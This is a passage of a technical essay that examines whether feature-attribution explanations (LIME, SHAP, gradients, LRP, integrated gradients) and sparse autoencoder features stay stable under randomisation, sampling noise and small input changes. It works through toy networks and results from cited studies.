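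In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the tests to rank methods. They proved that on a standard measure of image similarity, a heatmap of pure noise gets a nearly ideal score, because two samples of noise have nothing in common. Noisy methods such as the gradient therefore have an advantage. Randomising the later layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on the grass whatever the later weights are, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that skip layers, some information also bypasses the random weights.

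Binder and colleagues then compared the rankings with those from a different test, in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the opposite of their order in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test uses unnatural images and that its results depend on how the researcher alters them.

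Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a check on whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats passing it as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. This use of the test seems right, because a method that fails on a suitable task is a poor tool for debugging, but passing shows only that a method's output depends to some extent on the weights.

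Researchers have since applied the same idea to explanations of a network's internals. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The interpretability scores were often similar for the two. But features in the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while those in the trained models became less specific to single tokens in later layers.

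Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of how precisely researchers could edit the model's behaviour through the features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

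## The argument from small input changes

Randomisation tests check whether an explanation changes when the network does. Critics of LIME and SHAP often raise the opposite problem, which is that an explanation can change when almost nothing else has. For example, a network might give two nearly identical chest scans the same diagnosis with the same confidence, while the heatmap highlights a lung in one and a collarbone in the other. Some researchers take this as a reason to prefer model-driven explanations. Their argument has four premises:

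1. Researchers compute a data-driven explanation from an input and its neighbours, which are altered copies of it.
2. A small change to the input can alter this explanation greatly while the prediction stays the same.
3. A good explanation should not change when the prediction does not.
4. Model-driven explanations avoid this fault.

The conclusion is that researchers should explain a network by looking inside it.

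This numbered version is a reconstruction, because the researchers who come closest to it each make only part of the argument. *Actionable Model-Centric Explanations (Student Abstract)*, a two-page 2022 paper by Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues, is the nearest. They call LIME and SHAP "data-centric" and brittle, and recommend "model-centric" explanations for critical uses. However, they also describe the two kinds as complementary, and their evidence doesn't concern small input changes. They applied LIME and SHAP to a forest of ten decision trees that classified breast tumours from 30 features, and counted how often each feature ranked among the most important across the test cases. Rankings can differ between patients because different features decided their diagnoses.

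Meddage and colleagues state premise 1 when they describe data-driven explanations as depending on inputs. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), supports premise 3 on the grounds that unstable explanations must include some false ones. *XAI Handbook* (2021) comes close to the conclusion when it calls the flow of information through a model "much more direct evidence" of its decision process than LIME and SHAP provide.

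There are other reasons to look inside a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors with access to weights, activations and gradients can attack a system more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. This argument doesn't depend on premises 2 or 3.

### What depends on the input

Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of explanation. Any local explanation depends on the input. A gradient does, for example, because it is calculated at one particular point. An explanation that was the same for every input couldn't show why the network produced its output for a particular one.

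The word "neighbours" is also a little misleading. LIME gives most weight to altered inputs near the original, but exact Shapley values for the example network at (1, 1) also use its output at (0, 0), which isn't nearby. A small change to the input therefore changes the explanation only if it changes the network's output on the input itself or on one of these altered inputs.

Explanations can also depend on reference data. *Do not explain without context* (2021) shows this with partial dependence plots, which track how a model's average output varies with one feature. It applies one model to two similar datasets, for which the model's predictions differ by an average of 0.07. The plot shows a clear one-way relationship between a feature and the output on the original data, but no such relationship on the altered data. Tests of the effect of a small input change therefore have to keep the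 reference data fixed.

### The local Lipschitz measure

To test premise 2, researchers need a number for how far an explanation moves. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed this one:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over every x′ within a distance ε of x

E(x) is the list of scores for the input x, and the bars measure straight-line distance. L(x), called a local Lipschitz estimate, is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input within a small neighbourhood of x. The name comes from Lipschitz functions, whose rate of change is bounded. A lower L(x) means a more stable explanation.

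Nobody can try every x′, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimisation procedure that chooses each new x′ based on earlier results. They set ε to 0.1 and allowed 200 attempts per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. For categorical data, where a slight change has no meaning, they compared each case only with nearby real cases.

They tested seven methods. LIME, SHAP and occlusion are data-driven. The other four are model-driven: saliency maps, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and LRP.

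| Data | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial points with two features | A linear classifier and a two-layer network | LIME and SHAP were stable for the linear classifier but varied considerably between some neighbours for the network |
| Standard tables of data, including Boston house prices | Random forest | LIME and SHAP gave considerably different explanations for extremely close inputs |
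| COMPAS, on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending | Logistic regression | A search of about 600 test cases found the nearby pair whose explanations differed most for their distance |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | Small changes significantly affected all seven methods, and LIME most of all |
| Photographs | ResNet, a large image network | A saliency map changed greatly although the probability of "bull mastiff" went only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 |

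Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola plotted the values of L to compare methods, but said that no single value is right for every purpose. They concluded that most of the methods were not robust and that the data-driven ones were more prone to instability. The changes didn't have to be carefully chosen. In a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), they added random noise to an image of a digit. The explanations changed visibly, even though the predicted probability moved by no more than 0.0001.

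These results support premise 2, although the bull mastiff example involves a model-driven method. They are weaker evidence for comparing methods. Doubling every score in an explanation doubles L without changing which features look important, so a fair comparison needs scores on a common scale. LIME also draws random samples, so its scores can change even if the input doesn't.

### Sampling noise

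The example network, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how random sampling can inflate L. If a user estimates Shapley values at (1, 1) from one random order, the scores are either (0, 1) or (1, 0). At (1, 0.99) they are either (0, 0.99) or (0.99, 0). If the two runs draw different orders, the ratio between the change in the scores and the change in the input is about 141. The exact Shapley values fall only from 0.5 to 0.495 each, for a ratio of 0.71, so almost all of the apparent instability comes from the sampling.

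LIME's stability on the linear classifier in the 2018 experiments doesn't show how much of its instability elsewhere was noise. When a model is close to linear, LIME produces nearly the same linear fit whichever samples it uses. Its explanations could have been stable because the classifier's behaviour doesn't vary between neighbours, because sampling noise has little effect on the fit, or both.

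Running an explanation method repeatedly on an unchanged input measures the noise directly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) did this with four networks. Drebin+ and DAMD detect malicious Android apps, Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker finds vulnerabilities in source code. The researchers ran each method three times on the same inputs and calculated the share of the ten highest-scoring features that two runs had in common. For DAMD, which has far more features, they used the top 50.

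| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| LEMNA | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Gradient, integrated gradients and LRP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LEMNA is a relative of LIME designed for security software. For all three perturbation methods, fewer than half of the top features were the same between runs. The DAMD result is unsurprising, since some apps had about 520,000 features and LIME used 500 samples. But Mimicus+ has only 135 features, and more than half of LIME's top ten still differed between runs.

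The three model-driven methods score 1.00 because they perform the same calculation every time. Occlusion wasn't in the comparison, but it would also score 1.00, since it sends the network the same queries on every run. The test therefore separates random methods from deterministic ones, and it doesn't measure what happens when the input changes.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP for security work, which is close to the argument's conclusion, but they had other reasons too. They also set the highest-scoring features to zero and measured how quickly the network's score for its original answer fell. Averaged over the four systems, integrated gradients and LRP did best, LIME came third, just ahead of the plain gradient, and SHAP came last. On VulDeePecker, however, LIME did slightly better than integrated gradients (0.571 against 0.574, where lower is better), even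 though fewer than half of its top features recurred between runs. This may be because the network had several overlapping sets of evidence, so that removing any of them lowered the score.

Other researchers have also traced LIME's instability to its samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) investigated the sources of this instability after earlier work found that LIME coloured the same image differently from run to run. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME "unstable by design" because each run generates a new set of neighbours.

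### Exact scores and steep models

Without sampling noise, there is a limit to how far many data-driven scores can move. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that for exact Shapley values and occlusion scores

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · K · ‖x − x′‖

where d is the number of features and K is the steepest rate at which the model's output can change. The limit holds if the user fills in missing features with a fixed baseline or with values drawn at random from the data. For RISE it is half as large. In the example network, d is 2 and K is √2, so the scores can move at most four times as far as the input.

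Conditional replacements have a looser limit because the likely replacements change with the input, and they can change quickly if the features are strongly correlated.

The theorem doesn't refute premise 2, because K may be large. Consider a steeper network:

s(x) = min(1, max(0, 100(x₁ − 0.5)) + x₂)

The network returns 1 at both (0.51, 1) and (0.50, 1). With baseline (0, 0), the occlusion score of x₂ is 0 at the first point, because x₁ alone is enough to produce the output. At the second point x₁ contributes nothing, so hiding x₂ reduces the output to 0 and x₂ scores 1. The Shapley values likewise change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). These scores involve no sampling, and they change because the network uses its inputs differently at the two points.

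Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness of such attributions depends largely on the robustness of the model. They acknowledge that their limits are often far too cautious. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, 2√d is about 776, which would allow very large changes even if the model were not steep. The theorem gives no limit for the random forests in the 2018 experiments, whose outputs jump when a feature crosses a threshold.

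### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find LIME and SHAP unstable, but they define instability differently. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) applied both methods to a neural network for each of several tabular datasets. LIME and SHAP had average robustness scores so far below those of DeepLIFT, a model-driven method, that the researchers left them out of their main analysis. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured consistency across repeated runs. It attributed LIME's poor results to random perturbations and found that these results depended heavily on the type of classifier.

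*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) separates the two causes. The researchers replaced exact numbers, such as a person's age, with the midpoint of a range, and left the classifier unchanged. They compared the resulting change in each explanation with its noise, the change produced by a new random seed alone. When the ranges held equal numbers of people, LIME's scores changed by less than its noise, regardless of the number of ranges. SHAP's scores changed by more than its noise in every case. A researcher who compared only the scores before and after could have mistaken LIME's noise for a response to the input. LIME's linear models also typically accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the classifier's outputs near the input.

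In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three language models that are small by current standards. They had trained the models to classify reviews as positive or negative. They measured how similar the SHAP scores were for pairs of reviews with the same label, on a scale where 1 means that the two lists of scores are proportional and 0 means that they are unrelated. They repeated the measurement on paraphrased reviews.

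This kind of test can provide only weak evidence about premise 2. The average covers all pairs of reviews with the same label, not just a review and its paraphrase, and two reviews can be positive for different reasons. A paraphrase may also be a large change for the network even if it means the same thing to a reader. Sakib and colleagues note that their measure also picks up noise from SHAP.

Large language models add another source of noise because they usually generate text partly at random. The same prompt can produce different answers, so even a user who queries every subset of the features may get different Shapley values the next time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees of Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and they work out which guarantees still hold when it doesn't. Measuring the probability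 of a fixed answer avoids most of this noise.

Two other papers use similar language but concern different changes. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could become unreliable on data unlike the training data, even when the predictions were correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, but "stable" there means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained. Neither result shows what happens to an explanation when one input to one model changes slightly.

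### When an explanation should change

Premise 3 sounds like common sense, but a very simple function is enough to refute it:

m(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

A control panel that displays the higher of two temperature readings, x₁ and x₂, computes the same function as a small network with the formula x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The output is 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), but the first reading determines it in the first case and the second reading in the second.

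A user can find the local slopes with a few queries. At the first point, raising x₁ by 0.001 raises the output by 0.001, and raising x₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the slopes are (1, 0). At the second point they are (0, 1). An explanation that gave the same slopes at both points would be wrong for at least one point.

| Explanation | At (0.51, 0.50) | At (0.50, 0.51) | Change in scores ÷ change in input |
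|---|---|---|---|
| Local slopes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) | 1 |

The slopes show which reading would change the display if it rose slightly, and this switches completely between the two points. The Shapley values measure how much each reading added compared with zero. They barely change, because either reading alone would have produced an output of at least 0.50. Both explanations are correct at both points. If the points were ten times closer together, the ratio for the slopes would be 1,000, so a high value of L doesn't show that an explanation is false.

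A bank's model might refuse one applicant because of a low income and a very similar applicant because of debts just above a threshold. The model makes the same prediction for both, but for different reasons, so the explanations should differ too.

The 2025 survey claims that unstable explanations must include false ones. This claim is much stronger for repeated runs on the same input than for small changes to the input. If SHAP estimates a feature's Shapley value as 0.2 on one run and 0.6 on the next, with the same input and settings, at least one estimate is wrong. If the input has changed, both may be right. Two different counterfactuals can both be right even for the same input, as (0, 1) and (1, 0) are for the example network at (1, 1).

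A weaker rule is that noise in the input should affect a model's prediction and its explanation to a similar extent. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Wiegreffe and colleagues argued for this in work that tested models that produce a label together with an explanation in words. The rule allows explanations to be unstable where predictions are, but it is still too strict for local slopes, because noise of 0.01 can reverse the slopes of m while barely changing its output.

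*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) defends robustness as a guide to faithfulness. It argues that without robustness, several conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist, and that interpretations which survive small changes are more likely to reflect how the model works. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but an explanation can also be stable because it is uninformative. For one harmless Android app, Warnecke and his co-authors got a SHAP score of zero for every feature, because deleting features at random hardly ever made the network classify a harmless app as malicious. An all-zero explanation like this may well survive small changes to the input.

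Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves questioned premise 3, asking whether an explanation should be robust if the model isn't. They answered that it depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for bugs needs to see every influence on the output, including any background noise the model uses. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the predictions, such as a disease, needs the influences that hold across similar cases. A better version of premise 3 would be that an explanation should stay the same as long as the answer to the question it addresses does. An explanation that changes because of sampling noise violates this rule, but one that changes because the slopes of m reverse does not.

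### What more samples, averaging and guarantees cost

Drawing more samples reduces sampling noise. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to determine how many samples LIME needs for a stable explanation. The extra samples require more queries to the network without making the explanation less faithful, but they don't correct a bad approximation. With a neighbourhood width of 1, LIME's coefficients for the example network at (1, 1) converge to 0.73 as the number of samples grows.

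Removing the randomness takes less computation. DLIME, a variant that the 2025 survey describes, replaces random perturbations with a method based on clustering. A user can also fix the random seed so that LIME draws the same samples every time. Either change makes the result repeatable, but a fixed seed leaves the sampling error unchanged, and rerunning the method no longer reveals it.

For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) attributes unstable explanations partly to the samples themselves, which are "broken" sentences that LIME creates by deleting words. It proposes having a language model fill each gap with fluent text. The scores then depend partly on what that second model writes.

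A user can make an explanation less sensitive to small input changes by averaging the explanations of many noisy copies of the input. For m, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature, the average slopes are about (0.53, 0.47) at (0.51, 0.50) and (0.47, 0.53) at (0.50, 0.51). The ratio in the table falls from 100 to about 6. The averages describe the neighbourhood of each point accurately, but they wrongly suggest that both readings matter at the point itself, where a very small change in the lower reading has no effect.

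*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) measured this drawback for a smoothing method called MeTFA. Smoothing made some explanations slightly worse on traditional measures of faithfulness, but significantly better on new measures designed to take noise into account. These results are consistent with smoothing removing influences that are real at the exact input but disappear when the input changes slightly. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user wants to know what influences the output at that exact input or across nearby inputs.

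Guarantees go further by limiting how much an explanation can change. Making the model less steep is one way to tighten that limit. Lin and colleagues trained networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that Shapley values consistently changed less when the input changed. The explanation can be perfectly faithful to the new network, but this approach doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

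Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, instead wrap an existing classifier in a smoother one, which averages the outputs over randomly masked copies of the input. Their guarantee concerns whether the prediction stays the same when a user starts from the features the explanation selected and reveals some of the others, not when feature values change slightly. If each mask kept each feature half the time, independently, the smoothed version of the example network would return 0.25 at (1, 1) instead of 1. An explanation of the smoothed model may therefore be wrong about the original, and the smoothed model's predictions can be less accurate.

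Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, reduce this problem by accepting a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The guarantee works with any attribution method, and they found that mild smoothing balanced accuracy and stability better than the heavy smoothing that earlier guarantees required.

A guarantee can also apply to the heatmap rather than the model. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) smooth and simplify the heatmap to certify whether each pixel counts as important for every input change up to a given size. They applied this to 12 attribution methods on five image networks and report that the certified maps were still faithful. The simplification discards much of the detail in the original scores, including how much more one important pixel matters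 than another.

The most thorough remedy is to build stability into the model during training. In their companion paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed a network that calculates its output from a list of concepts and a coefficient for each. The coefficients serve as the explanation, and because the network uses them in its calculation, the explanation doesn't have to approximate a separate model. A penalty during training keeps the coefficients nearly constant between neighbouring inputs. The explanations were much more stable than those of the other methods they tested, including LIME and SHAP. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one they tried. On two other datasets they found a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy. The penalty also discourages the network from switching abruptly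 between inputs as m does, even where an abrupt switch would be correct.

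## Whether explanations from inside the model are steadier

Premise 4 is that model-driven explanations avoid the instability of LIME and SHAP. In 2018 tests by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, small changes to images of digits significantly affected both model-driven and data-driven methods, which counts against the premise. The example network, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows how a model-driven explanation can change abruptly while a data-driven one barely changes.

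### A gradient that jumps at a kink

At (0.5, 0.49), the neuron's sum is 0.5 + 0.49 − 1 = −0.01, so the output is 0. At (0.5, 0.52), the sum and the output are both 0.02. The output hardly changes, but the neuron goes from inactive to active, and the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1). These are the scores from six methods, with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one:

| Method | Kind | Scores at (0.5, 0.49) | Scores at (0.5, 0.52) | Change in scores ÷ change in input |
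|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Data-driven | 0 and 0 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | Data-driven | 0 and 0 | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients | Model-driven | 0 and 0 | 0.0098 and 0.0102 | 0.5 |
| LRP without the bias | Model-driven | 0 and 0 | 0.0098 and 0.0102 | 0.5 |
| LRP with the bias | Model-driven | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.52 | 24 |
| Gradient | Model-driven | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 47 |

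The gap remains after adjusting for the methods' different scales. If both features are between 0 and 1, each Shapley value in this network can range from 0 to 0.5, and here it changes by 2% of that range. Each gradient score can only be 0 or 1, so its change here covers the whole range.

Integrated gradients is as steady as Shapley values because only the last 2% of the line from the baseline lies beyond the kink. LRP with the bias jumps because each feature gets its full weighted value as soon as the neuron is active. So steadiness varies far more among the model-driven methods than between the steadiest of them and Shapley values.

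A gradient estimated from queries would jump too, so access to the weights doesn't cause the jump. The jump reflects a real difference in the model's behavior, since a slight increase in either feature has no effect at the first point and its full effect at the second.

### Image changes too small to see

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for such changes in image networks. They took 512 photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly, altered them slightly and compared the heatmaps before and after. They made the heatmaps with three model-driven methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares activations with those for a reference input.

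In the simplest test, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whichever method produced the heatmap. The researchers then searched for changes of the same size that would move the heatmap as far as possible without changing the predicted class, and these had much larger effects. In one picture, the prediction remained "trailer truck" while the heatmap shifted to a cloud above the truck.

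The heatmaps changed less than the 30% figure suggests. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 1,000 pixels are about 2% of the image, so many can drop out of that group while the heatmap looks much the same. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact and mainly disturbed small areas. Large shifts came from deliberate searches, which were least effective against integrated gradients.

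To explain the shifts, the researchers approximated how far the gradient of a class score S moves when the input changes by δ:

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

H, the Hessian, contains the rates at which the gradient itself changes. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere. For a single neuron with a smooth activation function g, the score is S = g(w · x), and each part of the gradient changes by the proportion

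(w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

The most damaging change shifts every feature by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Then w · δ is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. If d weights are equally large and their squares add up to 1, that sum is √d, which is 1.4 for two features and 388 for the 150,528 values of a colour image. Many invisible changes can therefore make w · δ large. But the straight-line distance the image moves is also ε√d, so in this example the local Lipschitz measure would not grow with the number of pixels.

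A prediction can stay the same while its heatmap changes because the two may be sensitive to different changes in the input. Using 1,000 small images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the gradient fastest and the direction that changes the prediction fastest. They concluded that the two directions can be at right angles.

They attribute the fragility to the network, not to the methods. A saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one particular input, both before and after the change. This is a fair defence, but it also applies to exact Shapley values, which change abruptly only where the network's outputs do. Anyone who accepts it for gradients can't reject data-driven explanations merely because they change.

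### A shift that the network cancels out

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested a change that makes no difference to the network's computation after the first layer's sums. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel value. The two networks have identical weights and differ only in the biases of the first layer:

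b₂ = b₁ − w · m

For an image shifted by m, the sum in a first-layer neuron is w · (x + m) + b₁ − w · m. This equals w · x + b₁, the sum in the original network, so every later activation and the output are also the same. The researchers argue that the explanation should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient multiplied by input, LRP, and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different ones.

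The example network gives the same result. Subtracting 1 from both features turns the formula into max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) and the input (1, 0.5) into (0, −0.5). The output is 0.5 in both versions.

| Explanation | Original network at (1, 0.5) | Shifted network at (0, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and −0.5 |
| LRP without the bias | 0.33 and 0.17 | 0 and 0.5 |
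| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.33 and 0.17 | 0 and −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the data | 0.33 and 0.17 | 0.33 and 0.17 |
| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and −0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline shifted with the data | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

LRP gives x₁ twice the score of x₂ before the shift and nothing after it. Shapley values also fail with an all-zero baseline, so this test doesn't favour either kind of explanation. These failures occur because the shift changes what zero represents. In the original digit images, zero is the black background. After the shift, it is the white of the pen strokes, so an all-zero baseline is a completely white image. Scores relative to a black image and scores relative to a white one measure different things, so they can differ without either being wrong.

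Shifting the baseline along with the data solves the problem only for users who know about the shift. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The checkerboard then appeared in the integrated gradients heatmaps for every baseline they tried, including a uniform image set to the darkest pixel value. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would have removed it from the heatmaps.

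### Exact explanations within a region

In a network of rectified linear units, the gradient jumps at kinks but is constant between them. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, built a method called OpenBox on this fact. For a given input, it works as follows:

1. Run the network and record which hidden neurons are active.
2. Replace each active neuron's output with its sum and each inactive neuron's output with zero. Only multiplication and addition remain.
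3. Multiply out the layers to get a single linear formula, Ŵx + b̂, for the class scores. The weights in Ŵ are the explanation.
4. Use the neurons' thresholds to find the region of inputs for which the same neurons stay active. The formula holds throughout that region.

The example network has two regions, separated by the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The formula is 0 in one region and x₁ + x₂ − 1 in the other. A network with N hidden neurons could have 2ᴺ regions, but many combinations of active neurons never occur. In one network with 22 hidden neurons, Chu and colleagues found that the training data produced 266 of about 4.2 million possible combinations.

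One experiment compared OpenBox with LIME on two small networks with ten hidden neurons each. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and the other coats from pullovers. For 600 test images per network, the experiment compared each image's explanation with that of the most similar image. OpenBox gave the two images identical explanations in about half of the cases, and LIME's explanations were less alike throughout. This supports premise 4 for LIME, although some of LIME's disadvantage may come from its random samples. In the other half, OpenBox's explanations could differ because the two images were in different regions. A larger network has more possible borders between regions because it has more neurons, so a small change to the input is more likely to cross one.

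Another advantage of OpenBox is that its thresholds show how far the input is from a border. The example network's explanation at (1, 1) holds for any change smaller than 0.71, but at (0.5, 0.52) a change of 0.014 can invalidate it. Someone with only query access could test nearby inputs but might miss a border between the ones they tested.

### What a neuron appears to mean

Explanations of a network's internals have a different weakness. Researchers usually find out what a neuron means by running the network on a sample of inputs, and the answer can depend on the sample. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The sentences from a dataset of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described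 an event. Those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie, out of a pocket or a coat. Each dataset suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

The researchers examined 25 neurons using four datasets totalling 624,712 sentences, and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the random draws. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents one concept, since an arbitrary combination of neurons produces one about as often.

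Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT's activations group sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic or style whatever the direction represents. Some patterns carry over between datasets. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering data.

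Using a different dataset is a much larger change than slightly altering one input. But the description of neuron 221 changed even though the network stayed the same. The researchers recommend testing any such description on several datasets.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with internal features that are supposed to have clearer meanings. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a text with a synonym and measured how those features responded. They used 50 altered versions of each text and five combinations of language model and autoencoder. On average, only 66–73% of the most active features were the same before and after the change. However, the features they had selected as the strongest for a text never switched off, and those they had selected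 as the weakest never switched on.

Some of this change is legitimate, since a feature may respond to a particular word rather than its meaning. Li and colleagues also searched for the single-word changes that would reduce the overlap most. These changes lowered it to roughly 20–30%, but simple classifiers could still detect the text's general subject or tone from the language model's activations almost as well as before. This suggests that much of the instability came from the autoencoder's description of the activations.

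A feature can also fail to respond when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts similar to those that activated a feature. Many features that looked easy to interpret often stayed inactive on the new texts, even though human judges confirmed the similarity. Across seven types of autoencoder, wider ones, which have more features, were less reliable on average.

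Training an autoencoder also adds randomness. It starts from random values, so a new random seed can produce different features from the same model and data, much as LIME can produce different scores from new samples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the features of two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They counted a pair as shared if both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back pointed in similar directions. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each. Some of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so inspecting a single autoencoder wouldn't show that they depend on the seed.

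Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

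Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered nearly the same set of directions in every run. A claim about the whole group may therefore hold for every seed even if a claim about one of its features does not. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference:

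| Autoencoder type | Features active per token | Stable features | Unstable features | Variation in activations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each token, and the other two newer types have similar aims. In these results, the more stable a type is, the less of the activations it accounts for. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several runs and building a new autoencoder from those most likely to reappear.

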